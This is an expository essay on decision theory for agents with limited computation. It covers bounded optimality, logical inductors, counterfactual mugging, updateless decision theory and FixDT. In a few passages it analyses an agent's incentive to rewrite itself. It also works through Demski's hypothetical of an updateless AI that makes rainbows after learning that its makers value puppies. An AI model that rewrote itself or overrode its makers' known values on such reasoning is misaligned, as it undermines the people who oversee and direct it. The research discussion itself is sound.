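John Gittins proved that in some problems where a gambler tries slot machines with unknown odds, the gambler does best by scoring each machine separately and playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that an agent can't always choose what to think about in this way, because the best computation can depend on all the alternatives, including one whose value is already known. Suppose option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and all these values are equally likely. Learning the value of either option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If there is also a third option worth exactly 0, the agent should examine option 1 first, which leads to an expected payoff of 1.05, compared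 with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, which leads to an expected payoff of 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with option 1.

Computing also differs from forced exploration, because simulating a bad action usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues therefore object to UCT, a popular method of searching game trees that chooses simulations as a gambler would choose slot machines. It simulates poor-looking moves too rarely, and it has no rule for when to stop simulating and move.

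As a compromise, they propose a "blinkered" policy, which allows for any number of further computations but treats them as if they will all concern the same option. It would find the good plan for the bet on two digits, since both digits concern one option. In a test with 25 options and a wide range of penalties for computing, it did better than every other policy they tried, while the policy based on only one step ahead stopped improving as the penalty shrank. For Go, they used rough upper limits on the value of each simulation to choose which first moves to simulate and when to stop. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, this version won 64 per cent of its games against UCT.

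Recent work applies the same theory to language models. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives the rule that a model should stop reasoning exactly when continuing is no better than answering now, after accounting for the computation it would use. The rule is familiar, and estimating the value of continuing is still the hard part. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) discusses a result by Hammar and colleagues on when a model should stop revising its own answer. Their threshold does not depend on how many rounds are left.

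*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* studies a step that gives a learner a new family of hypotheses but reduces its immediate reward. The benefit is spread over all the remaining rounds. For example, if the step reduces reward by 0.5 now and adds 0.02 to the reward from each later decision, it is worthwhile only if more than 25 decisions remain. Most agents built on logical inductors consider only the current round's reward, so they would never take this step.

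The same paper reports Jhawar and Wang's result that no such method can always select the right step when the available evidence looks the same in situations that call for different steps. It also reports that Fan and colleagues gave reasoning models several questions with one shared budget and found that the models responded only weakly to how many points each question was worth.

### Leaving the choice to the designer

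An agent doesn't have to work out the value of each computation if its designer has done so in advance. Suppose an agent chooses every day between a remote digit and a sure reward x, where x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Computing the digit uses resources worth 0.15, and the computation is worth more than that only when x is between 0.3 and 0.7. The table compares four programs the designer could install.

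| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always computes the digit | 0.600 |
| Never computes the digit | 0.625 |
| Computes it if x is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.645 |
| Spends 0.03 a day working out whether to compute it | 0.615 |

The last program makes the same choices as the third, but it would have done better never to think about the matter at all.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use this kind of comparison to define rationality for limited agents, after rejecting several other definitions. Perfect rationality requires an agent always to take the best action at once, which no real machine can do in any but the simplest environments. A weaker definition requires only that the agent eventually reach the right answer, but a chess program that meets it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Good's "type II" rationality accounts for the resources that deliberation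 uses by having the agent choose the best computations for each decision. But finding those is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem.

Their alternative is bounded optimality. Given a machine M and an environment E, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

the l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of programs the machine can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in E. Some program always meets this standard if the set is finite, whereas no program may be able to choose perfect actions or perfect sequences of computations. Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate them with an automated mail sorter that has to read addresses before the letters go past. They also define a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when it runs on a machine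 that is faster by some constant factor.

This leaves the hard part to the designer, because the rule in the table is best only if the designer is right about how x varies and what the computation costs. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design, whereas their auction works for any sequence of decisions, but only in the long run. They also argue that no theory could tell an agent the best way to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for every possible problem. A designer who has to predict other agents, or whom other agents predict, may face the same paradoxes of self-reference that the agent would have faced.

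Bounded optimality and the betting standard can also favor different programs. The best program in the table doesn't have to price any sentence except those about the day's digit. A program that also priced every other sentence well enough to keep traders from profiting would waste computation if no decision depended on those prices.

### Deciding how long to decide

The last program in the table loses money because it spends 0.03 on a question whose answer is worth only 0.02. It could avoid this loss by first checking whether the question is worth asking, but that check would also cost money. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes this as a regress of decision problems, in which a person has to choose how to decide, then how to choose that, and so on. In daily life everyone stops somewhere, and the philosophical problem is to explain what could make stopping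 there rational.

One approach is to accept the first level of metareasoning and limit the resources it uses. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) ask what share of an agent's resources should go to planning its problem solving, since resources used for planning can't be used to carry out the solution. This approach still requires someone to work out the ideal share.

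Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, extends the regress beyond every finite level. The result is a model of how the agent sees all its options, including every way of improving its view of them. Thinking for another hour is then one more option alongside the ordinary ones, and the agent takes the option it perceives as best. Lipman concludes that economists can consistently model a person of limited rationality as choosing the best way to decide. This answers an objection to the models but gives the person little guidance, because the option that looks best may be a poor one.

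The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their research group object that weighing the costs of thinking leads to an infinite regress. They recommend simple rules of thumb instead, which they call "fast and frugal" heuristics. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replies that in certain cases these heuristics lead to an endless series of decisions about which decision method to use.

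Philosophers have also tried changing what rationality demands. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses two such strategies. One weakens the norms so that a limited agent can meet them. The other judges an action by how well the agent deliberated, so an agent that thought for a sensible length of time can be rational even if a better action was available. Mongin (2000) goes further in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, taking the regress as a significant argument that an agent can optimise without being rational.

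The regress shows that an agent cannot justify all its thinking by more thinking, so some part of its program has to run without the agent having chosen it. This is not much of a practical problem if that part takes little computation and its designer, or past experience, has made it good. Comparing x with 0.3 and 0.7 takes almost no computation, so the agent would gain nothing by first checking whether to make the comparison.

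Whether a further level of reasoning is worth the resources it uses is then partly an empirical question. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compared an agent that explicitly reasons about which work to do next with more direct ways of controlling the same language models on equal budgets. At the main budget settings, the agent did better in every such comparison across four benchmarks and three models, so at least one extra level was worthwhile on those tasks.

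### Whether an inductor could price its own computations

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a logical inductor might help another program decide what to compute. A program working on Goldbach's conjecture could use a partly trained inductor to identify which other mathematical facts are likely to be related. Sometimes the program might determine that training the inductor further was the best use of its time. Garrabrant and colleagues call these ideas purely speculative, but the inductor already provides some of the probabilities that such a program would need.

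Let φ be the sentence "this digit is a 1", and suppose its price today is 50 cents. The inductor does not expect the price to move in any particular direction, but it may well expect it to move. For a later day m, it can estimate

Eₙ[max(Pₘ(φ), 0.6)],

which is what the agent expects to get if it waits until day m and then chooses. If the inductor is sure that the price will still be 50 cents on day m, this is 0.6, so waiting is pointless. If it expects to know the digit by then, this is 0.8. Anyone can check the estimate on day m, because the prices are computable, so traders can profit from systematic errors in it. But this gives only the value of waiting while the inductor follows its usual timetable. To choose between two computations, the agent needs to value each of them separately, including the one it will not run.

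Such beliefs can be more constrained than beliefs about untaken actions, because what a program prints doesn't depend on whether the agent runs it. If the program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove what it prints, and the proof will eventually appear on the inductor's list, so bets on the output are never called off. If a rich trader held the price of "this digit is a 1" at one cent every day, for a new digit each day, it would have to pay out on about half of the digits. The benefit of computing the digit also becomes known. It would have been 0.4 if the digit is a 1, because the agent would have received 1 instead of 0.6, and nothing if the digit is a 0.

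The agent can lose this advantage if it decides whether to run the computation by comparing its expected payoff given that it does with its expected payoff given that it does not. The first estimate depends on conditional contracts, which are void on every day when the agent doesn't compute. A rich trader could therefore hold that estimate at 0.3 forever, and the agent would keep taking the 0.6 without computing, just as it kept taking the five-dollar note. To avoid this, the agent should price the possible outputs directly and work out for itself what it would do after each.

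Traders can profit from correcting a false belief only if their bets settle. The standard inductor's list eventually includes every theorem, but a practical agent may learn only the results of computations it has chosen to run. If it thinks the digit has only a one per cent chance of being a 1, it values the computation at 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004. If the computation uses resources worth 0.05, the agent never runs it, and a trader that has worked out the digit can never collect its winnings. The false belief then persists for the same reason as a spurious counterfactual. Even a complete list doesn't help much if the proof takes a million years to appear, because the agent will have decided long before.

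Simulations are also limited because they show only what the agent's model predicts. An agent can simulate taking a ten-dollar note from a sealed envelope, and bets on the simulation's output can settle even if the agent never opens the envelope. But if the model is wrong about the contents, running the simulation more often will not correct the mistake.

The agent can randomly choose to run some computations it would otherwise never run, so that bets on their results sometimes settle. This is forced exploration applied to thinking, and it is usually much safer than trying actions at random, because an unhelpful computation wastes only time. But some computations are better left undone even if they would take no time.

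## When learning a logical fact makes an agent worse off

Learning a logical fact can leave an agent much poorer, even if the fact takes no resources to compute, when a predictor rewards the agent in one case for what it would do in another. Under a betting standard, knowing more never hurts, because a trader who learns a digit of pi can always decline to bet on it. Similarly, an agent can ignore the result of a computation and do what it would have done anyway, so the computation's value is never negative before subtracting the resources it uses. This assumes that nobody else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do with the result.

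### Counterfactual mugging

Suppose a predictor picks a remote digit of pi that neither it nor the agent has computed. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 in the even case. This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a problem that originally used a coin toss. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2024), by a pseudonymous researcher called Diffractor, discusses the pi version with these amounts.

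Before anyone knows the digit, an agent that would pay expects ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and one that would refuse expects $0. But once the agent learns that the digit is even, paying just costs it $10. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following CDT or EDT refuse then, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

### A bit that the predictor does not know

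Garrabrant builds the same conflict into the choice between 5 and 10. Each day there is a bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit when it acts. The predictor uses a much more powerful logical inductor, with prices Qₙ, but it learns the bits much later. The payoff is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000.

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take 5 when the bit is 0. The predictor knows what the agent would do in either case. The table leaves out the division by 1,000 and any exploration.

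| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs takes 10 whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, so taking 10 is better than taking 5. If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which the agent can no longer change. This agent averages 10 a day, while the best policy averages 57.5.

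Forced exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee explorations. The reward depends on what the agent chooses when the bit is 0, and exploring on those days only confirms that 10 gives a higher reward. The agent's beliefs are accurate, so no trader can profit by correcting them.

An agent that did not know the bit would do much better. It would have to act the same way in both cases, and exploration would teach it that taking 5 pays 55 on average and taking 10 pays 10. Knowing the bit therefore costs Garrabrant's agent 45 a day. The same knowledge would be worth 2.5 a day to an agent that used it only to take 10 when the bit is 1. (Garrabrant has a random draw settle each bit, but a digit of pi that the agent had computed and the predictor had not would have the same effect.)

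Garrabrant thinks situations like this come up all the time. People who have no secret may still want others to think they might have one. Someone who says "there is no deal" when there is none, and "no comment" when there is one, gives the deal away by refusing to comment. To keep the deal secret, they would have to refuse to comment even when there is no deal, which may look rude.

He says poker is all about this. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, the pot contains $10, and the player can bet $10 more. An opponent who knows that the player never bluffs will fold to every bet, so the player wins the pot only with strong hands, for an average of $5 a hand. If the player also bets on half of the weak hands and the opponent calls every bet, strong hands win $20 and bluffs lose $10, for an average of $7.50 a hand. Every bluff loses money, but the opponent calls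 bets on strong hands only because the player sometimes bluffs.

The agent in Garrabrant's problem also has a reason to rewrite itself. Before it learns the day's bit, it can foresee that it will take 10 whatever the bit is, and so earn 10. It would give up as much as 47.5 to become an agent that follows the best policy. Garrabrant regards this incentive to self-modify as a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for understanding what an agent using it will end up doing.

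### Choosing a policy from the prior

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the loss by choosing a policy instead of an action. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff under its prior, the probability distribution it had before observing anything, and follows that policy whatever it observes. It picks the policy worth 57.5 in Garrabrant's problem and pays in counterfactual mugging.

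This does not require the agent to avoid information, since the best policy in the table uses the bit. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an updateless agent's learning as reacting to new information the way its past self would have wanted.

A Bayesian agent can follow this rule because its current beliefs are its prior updated on its observations, so it can set the observations aside. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its prices on day one million come from a million days of trading, not from updating its day-one prices on a list of theorems, and the earliest prices may be nonsense. As Demski puts it in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent has to think to find out which policy is best, and while thinking it may learn the fact it was supposed to ignore.

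Universal inductors were an attempt to supply the missing prior. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. Each distribution obeys the laws of probability, which an ordinary logical inductor's prices may break on any given day. The distributions also start with no theorems. To reason about arithmetic, one matches bits to sentences and conditions on the theorems proved so far. Leaving some theorems out might seem to make an agent updateless.

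Garrabrant reports that universal inductors do not work for this purpose. One difficulty is that the distribution changes each day as the inductor computes more, so there is still no fixed starting point. Someone would also still have to decide which theorems to keep, because an agent that left them all out would lose the arithmetic it needs to compare policies.

### Policy selection

Policy selection, the method that Abram Demski (writing as abramdemski) also applied to Agent Simulates Predictor, uses an early stage of the inductor in place of a prior. On day n, the agent goes back to the prices from a much earlier day m = f(n). It considers a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the day-n prices as input and returns an action. It picks the policy p with the highest

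Eₘ[U | the agent follows p],

runs that program on the day-n prices, and does what the program returns. The agent therefore uses its latest knowledge, but only in the way that the early prices recommended.

The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. With many policies and rough estimates, the policy that looks best is likely to be one the market overrates. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can bet against all the policies near the top, and this bias disappears.

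In counterfactual mugging, the agent eventually pays as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute. In Garrabrant's problem, an early market that gives the bit even odds can find the policy worth 57.5.

Policy selection also gives a sensible answer to XOR blackmail. A blackmailer who can predict both the agent and a rare disaster sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. An agent that would pay gets the letter only when there is no disaster, so paying is evidence against a disaster but doesn't prevent one. The early market assigns the same probability to a disaster under either policy, so the agent doesn't pay.

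Choosing f is difficult. If the agent picks its policy too late, the early market's prices already reflect the digit, and the agent refuses to pay. If it picks too early, the prices are too uninformed for it to choose well. A slower-growing f makes the agent pay for digits that are easier to compute, but, as abramdemski says, the agent must then take crazier possibilities seriously. If f were the logarithm of the logarithm, then on day one million the agent would rely on prices from about day 3, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about such early prices. In Troll Bridge, no choice of f helps, because any early stage that keeps advancing eventually reaches the proof that crossing is bad.

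In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier market decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra levels protect better against learning too much, but also lead to more silly decisions by the earliest market. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because deciding too early or too late means having learned too little or too much. An agent could know exactly which facts to ignore only by luck or by having already thought about them.

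### Asking an earlier self

An early self also has to answer questions that it never considered. A logical inductor is badly suited to this because it prices only a limited number of sentences on any given day, and each price can depend on all the others, so an agent can't go back and add one more. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes a different kind of market, in which sentences are grouped by length and traders carry their money from shorter sentences to longer ones. When traders bet on sentences of length n, they can see only the prices of sentences of length n or shorter, from the same day or earlier. The agent can then compute the early price of any sentence by solving a finite number of finite problems.

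In this scheme, the early self may think for a time proportional to the length of the question. It can't compute the trillionth digit of pi in the time it takes to read the request, so it would pay if the request concerned that digit, but it can work out the third digit and would refuse to pay if the request concerned that one. The scheme gives a reason for setting the limit on the early self's thinking at a particular point, which policy selection lacked.

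The early prices of very long sentences may still be worthless. A trader who bets on them waits so long for its money that it is absent from the market on most days. It also costs traders almost nothing to claim that some distant action matters enormously, and such claims can lock in terrible decisions. Diffractor thinks that an auction could make traders stake real money on these claims, but had not worked out how.

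*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, from the same series, discusses when an agent should defer to its past self. Under certain assumptions, a logical inductor comes to expect that it will do better if it thinks longer before acting. One of these assumptions fails if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but is too weak to predict what the agent would decide later.

Diffractor proposes using different beliefs for different effects of an action. The agent judges effects on its own future by its current beliefs, and effects on cases that did not happen by the beliefs of its most recent self that did not yet know which case it was in. Suppose the bit in Garrabrant's problem is 0. The self that did not know this would have valued the reward at ½ × 100 and the loss from taking 5 at ½ × 5, so the agent takes 5. It isn't bound by a promise, and would take the other option if that paid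 over 100 more. By November 2024, Diffractor had published five of the ten planned posts in *UDT1.01*, and the algorithm itself was due in the eighth.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including several kinds of updateless agent, keep their properties over time when they can rewrite themselves.

### Whether paying is a mistake

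Many people think that an agent should act on what it knows. Once it knows that the digit is even, it knows that nobody will ever give it the $100. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could never have been odd. If the predictor uses the same digit every week, an updateless agent hands over $10 every week forever for the sake of a case that arithmetic rules out.

According to *Coherent Care*, a recent essay by Demski, the philosophers Will MacAskill and Daniel Herrmann think the two sides are answering different questions. On their view, paying may be the best policy even though refusing is the best action once the agent knows the digit. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that the reason to pay lies outside decision theory, in something like cooperation with one's past self.

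Refusing to pay doesn't have to involve an inconsistency either. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points to sophisticated choice, a standard theory in which an agent makes only plans it expects to carry out. Such an agent foresees that it will refuse, so it never plans to pay. Wei Dai replies that, if it could, the agent would still turn itself into one that pays.

*Coherent Care* defends UDT by comparing whole decision procedures. It treats a decision problem as a function that takes a procedure and returns a result. The function may call the procedure several times, including in cases that a predictor only imagines. The procedure that pays does better on average. But the essay accepts that UDT has a drawback, because someone must supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it includes. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those beliefs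 and causal information.

Refusing to update can also make an agent ignore evidence that it clearly should use. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines an AI that will soon learn whether its makers value rainbows or puppies, which are equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. Suppose these people care equally about what the AI would have done in the other case. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200, or 100, while making what the makers value is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90, or 95, so an AI following UDT makes rainbows even after learning that its makers value puppies.

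Demski's remedy is to treat the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent acts on its latest beliefs, so neither hypothesis can end up worse off than that. In this example no policy is better for both, so the AI makes whatever its makers value. The same rule can justify refusing the mugger. If the parties are "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd", paying makes the first worse off, so they don't agree to pay. *Coherent Care* likewise allows an agent to refuse if it cares only about the world it is really in.

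Updateless agents may also do badly against each other. In a game of chicken, each wants to commit to going straight before it learns what the other will do. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". By 2019, being updateless still seemed worthwhile to him for empirical facts but not for logical ones, though he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that division. The agent would update on its computations but not on its observations, so it would pay if the predictor had tossed a coin and refuse if the predictor had used a digit of pi. The commenter doubts that muggings based on logical facts are common. Soto replies that bargaining can create equivalent situations, and that there is no sharp line between what an agent observes and what it computes.

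The commenter's further claim, that this arrangement never discourages clear thinking, is false in Garrabrant's problem if the bits are digits of pi. The agent would have good reason not to compute the digits, because it would earn 10 a day if it did and 55 if it didn't.

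## Whether belief and action can share one standard

More accurate beliefs can leave an agent worse off, as in Garrabrant's problem. Agents built on logical inductors usually form beliefs with a market and choose actions with a separate rule. Some researchers would instead judge the whole agent by its rewards, and others would drop the separate rule by treating an action as a kind of belief.

### Why predictions are easier to correct

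The best argument for separating belief from choice is that predictions get better feedback. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski (2019) asks how an agent can use results to improve its strategy. A forecaster who gave rain a 30 per cent chance and then sees rain can work out how every other forecast would have scored, and so knows that a higher one would have been better. An agent that takes the five-dollar note and receives 0.5 doesn't know whether to take it less often, because it hasn't seen what reward the ten would have brought. If rewards come late, the agent may not know which action produced them.

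Demski therefore suspects that an agent has to learn to act by first learning to predict. In some reinforcement learners, for example, one part (the critic) learns to predict total future reward, and another (the actor) shifts towards actions that raise that prediction.

Keeping belief and action separate may also protect the agent's beliefs. In the 1970s John Holland began work on systems of small rules that paid one another for help with a task. A rule that produced a good result received money and passed some back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules then accumulated money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Demski sees a similar danger in letting an agent's practical aims influence what it believes.

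Separating belief from action guarantees little about the agent's choices. Any agent that maximises expected payoff chooses what is best according to its beliefs, including one that takes five dollars forever. Demski has become sceptical of agents that learn only by updating their beliefs and use a fixed choice rule. If practical aims must not affect how an agent forms beliefs, it is also hard to direct its thinking to the questions that matter.

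Policy-gradient methods improve an agent's actions directly from rewards, by strengthening whatever it just did in proportion to the reward that followed. If the agent is equally likely to take the five or the ten, each ten moves it twice as far towards tens as each five moves it towards fives, so it drifts towards the ten without estimating what the other note would have paid. But it has to keep taking both. If it starts with a 1 per cent chance of taking the ten, the average drift in its log odds is about 25 times slower than at even odds. The method is also noisy, and as far as Demski can tell it works only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations. Evolution similarly improves organisms directly, through how many offspring they leave, but an animal can't learn from that during its own life.

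### Judging the agent by its rewards

Vanessa Kosoy, who works from learning theory, argued in a 2019 discussion with Demski that researchers should first say what an agent must achieve. Her usual answer is a limit on regret. This limit concerns only reward, but the algorithms she uses to prove it randomly choose a model of the environment, weighted by probability, and act on it. Prediction is therefore useful because it helps the agent get more reward. She was not convinced that formal logic had any comparable use.

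Demski answered with the example of chess, where an agent that has learned the rules can improve by thinking through possible games without playing any. He wanted a standard that explained why reasoning could prepare an agent for situations it had never seen.

Kosoy thought an agent could get this benefit without proving theorems. She imagined a reinforcement learner connected to a computer. Unlike a logical inductor, it would decide for itself which programs to run. Suppose it learns from a few observations that some physical process behaves like a short but slow program. In its spare time, it discovers that a long, fast program gives the same outputs. It can now predict the process quickly enough to act. It would have needed far more observations to learn the long program from them alone. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

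She also described a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that requires no proofs. Each program must always have an answer ready, because the game may stop at any step. One program starts by answering "cooperate", simulates its opponent, and then copies the opponent's answer. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that always defects gets 4 if the game stops before the copying program reacts, and 1 otherwise. Cooperating would get it 3, so defecting is better only if the chance of stopping that early is above two thirds.

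In a later discussion, Kosoy asked why anyone should care that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. She thinks standards for belief should follow from standards for action. Demski agreed that this was a weakness of the betting approach, but he still valued the approach because it implies so many properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

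Judging an agent by its rewards requires choosing what to compare them with, and Demski said he was unsure which notion of regret was relevant. The choice matters because in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the deterministic agent with the least regret was not the one that earned the most. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) does not have to meet a regret standard.

In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy discussed her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, which uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. If a hypothesis specifies only that a bet pays between 0.3 and 0.9 on average, the agent plans for the worst case, so it values the bet at 0.3 and prefers a sure 0.5. The aim is to ensure that the agent does not do much worse than the best payoff guaranteed by any of its correct hypotheses. For example, if one correct hypothesis is that a sealed envelope always pays 1,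 an agent with this guarantee must eventually learn to take the envelope. The agent is pessimistic about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it need not be pessimistic about every untested hypothesis. Such guarantees need further assumptions, such as that there are no traps, and Kosoy said the exact conditions still needed work. Demski thinks these agents may well cross Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that do badly. That would solve the problem without explaining what was wrong with the reasoning that kept other agents off the bridge.

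### Actions as beliefs that come true

A robot's motor could be wired to turn on whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will turn on. The robot would then start the motor by coming to believe that it will start. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) develops this idea into a decision theory in which an agent chooses only its beliefs. Garrabrant supplied the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory".

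Let p be the probabilities the agent adopts, and let f(p) be the probabilities that it thinks would be correct if it adopted them. The agent must choose a p for which

p = f(p),

so that its beliefs don't refute themselves. If several meet this condition, it takes the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires f to be continuous, which ensures that at least one exists.

In the five-and-ten problem, let p be the agent's probability for "I will take 10". Suppose the agent takes the five if p is below 0.49 and the ten if p is above 0.51, with the chance of taking the ten rising steadily from zero to one in between.

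| Probability of "I will take 10" | What the agent does | Is the belief accurate? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes 5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Takes 5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Takes each half the time | Yes | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | Takes 10 | No | 1 |
| 1 | Takes 10 | Yes | 1 |

An agent that is sure it will take 5 is right every day, and so is an agent that is sure it will take 10. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one belief over the other. An agent using FixDT chooses between them by utility, so it takes 10.

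The theory treats an action as a part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't need a separate list of possible actions. The agent's hand moves when the agent expects it to, just as a bank may fail when a newspaper predicts its failure. But to choose well, the agent has to know how the world would respond to beliefs it does not hold.

Demski explains why this is hard to learn. Suppose the agent averages two hypotheses about f, the correct one and one in which the true chance of taking the ten is always half the probability the agent assigns to it. If the correct hypothesis has a weight of 20 per cent, the agent can't consistently be sure of taking the ten, because the average would then be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. The only consistent belief is p = 0, so the agent takes the five. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights never change.

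If the two hypotheses start with equal weights, p = 2/3 is also consistent, because ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. The agent adopts this belief because it has the higher expected payoff, and takes the ten. The correct hypothesis assigned this action probability 1 and its rival assigned it only ⅓, so the correct hypothesis's weight rises to 75 per cent. As with the rich trader, the outcome depends on the starting weights. Demski suggests that BRIA may be the best remedy for the problem of untaken actions, but he has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

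### What an agent can learn about its own control

An agent can learn some self-fulfilling beliefs from experience. Suppose a motor runs 79 per cent of the time when a robot expects it to run 60 per cent of the time. The results push the robot's belief upwards, and the robot can learn that its expectations control the motor. If the motor ran only 50.4 per cent of the time with the same expectation, the results would pull the belief back towards one half.

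A reviewer of Demski's essay worked through a case in which the robot controls one of two switches, the other flips at random, and the robot doesn't know which is which. If it gives the two possibilities equal weight and its motor responds like the first motor, the strongest prediction it can consistently make about either switch is about 68 per cent. The switch it controls then comes out as predicted 85 per cent of the time and the other only half the time, so the robot soon learns which one it controls. If its motor responds like the second motor, its only consistent belief about each switch is one half, so it has no other prediction to choose.

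Experience may reinforce bad beliefs. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them, so that about five per cent more occur than it predicts. If it forecasts 20, there are 21, and if it then forecasts 21, there are about 22. The network could report lower numbers, but those would no longer be honest forecasts, and viewers might learn to adjust them back up.

In the five-and-ten problem, experience reinforces both low and high probabilities of taking the ten. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.2 takes the five, and so becomes surer that it will take the five next time. An agent that starts at 0.8 takes the ten and becomes surer that it will take the ten again.

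One could build the hand to favour better outcomes. For example, it could take the ten with a probability halfway between p and 1, which would make p = 1 the only consistent belief. But the hand would then need information that the ten is better. Demski objects that it might as well make the whole decision, which would bring back the separate choice rule.

Richard Ngo (2026), in *Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, looks for a gentler way to favour good outcomes. He starts from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts by predicting its own behaviour. The agent's goals are beliefs to which it assigns artificially high probabilities. In his example, a runner has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't. She gives herself a 25 per cent chance of training, so her chance of winning is 12 per cent. If she instead fixes her chance of winning at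 28 per cent, she can make her beliefs consistent by raising her chance of training to 75 per cent.

Yet if she only wants to win, she should train for certain. If she fixed her chance of winning above 36 per cent, no amount of training would make her beliefs consistent, so she would have to believe something false about the race.

Ngo proposes a slight upward pull on the belief that she will win. Evidence constrains her beliefs about the effects of training, but not her belief about whether she will train, because whatever she believes about that comes true. Even a very small pull could therefore raise the probability she assigns to training almost to one.

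This would also work in the five-and-ten problem if the agent took the ten with probability exactly p and knew what each note paid. If it falsely believed that the ten paid nothing, the pull would favour the five. With the hand in the table, an agent that is sure it will take the five stays sure of it, because a small pull can't raise p past one half. Ngo recognises that agents may get stuck this way, and tentatively suggests that they explore hypothetical situations without interference from their existing beliefs. That requires a kind of counterfactual reasoning that nobody yet knows how to build.

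### Whether the agent simply prefers five dollars

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, in a 2026 series of essays written with Ngo as mentor, suggests that an inductor stuck on the five may not be making a mistake. The standard algorithm produces a logical inductor whatever order it lists the traders in, but different orders favour different beliefs. Vazquez Nuñez proposes treating this inductive bias as a kind of preference. On this view, the agent strongly prefers the five, and a utility function that ranks the ten higher is the wrong description of the agent. Someone who wanted an agent that takes the ten could reorder the traders.

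A companion essay, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), defines goals in a way that supports this. It treats an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent holds it. A goal is something the agent considers both probable and dependent on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty when it is about to drink a glass of water. Having five dollars is therefore a goal for the stuck agent, but having ten is not, because the agent considers that improbable. The essay acknowledges that this definition excludes ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. It suggests that these may be biases so strong that the agent's other beliefs adjust to fit them.

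The proposal is most plausible for a system that only predicts. Such a system has no payoff to maximise, so its biases may be the closest thing it has to preferences. The proposal is less plausible for Garrabrant's agent, which does have a payoff to maximise.

One way to tell a preference from a false belief is to make the agent take the ten. In the racetrack example, the agent was made to take it twice and then kept taking it by choice. Someone who preferred five-dollar notes would have gone back to them. Another way is to offer the agent bets. Consider a contract that pays a dollar if the ten turns out to pay 1, and is void if the agent doesn't take the ten. At its own prices, the agent would sell this contract for a few cents, and a preference for fives would not explain such a low price.

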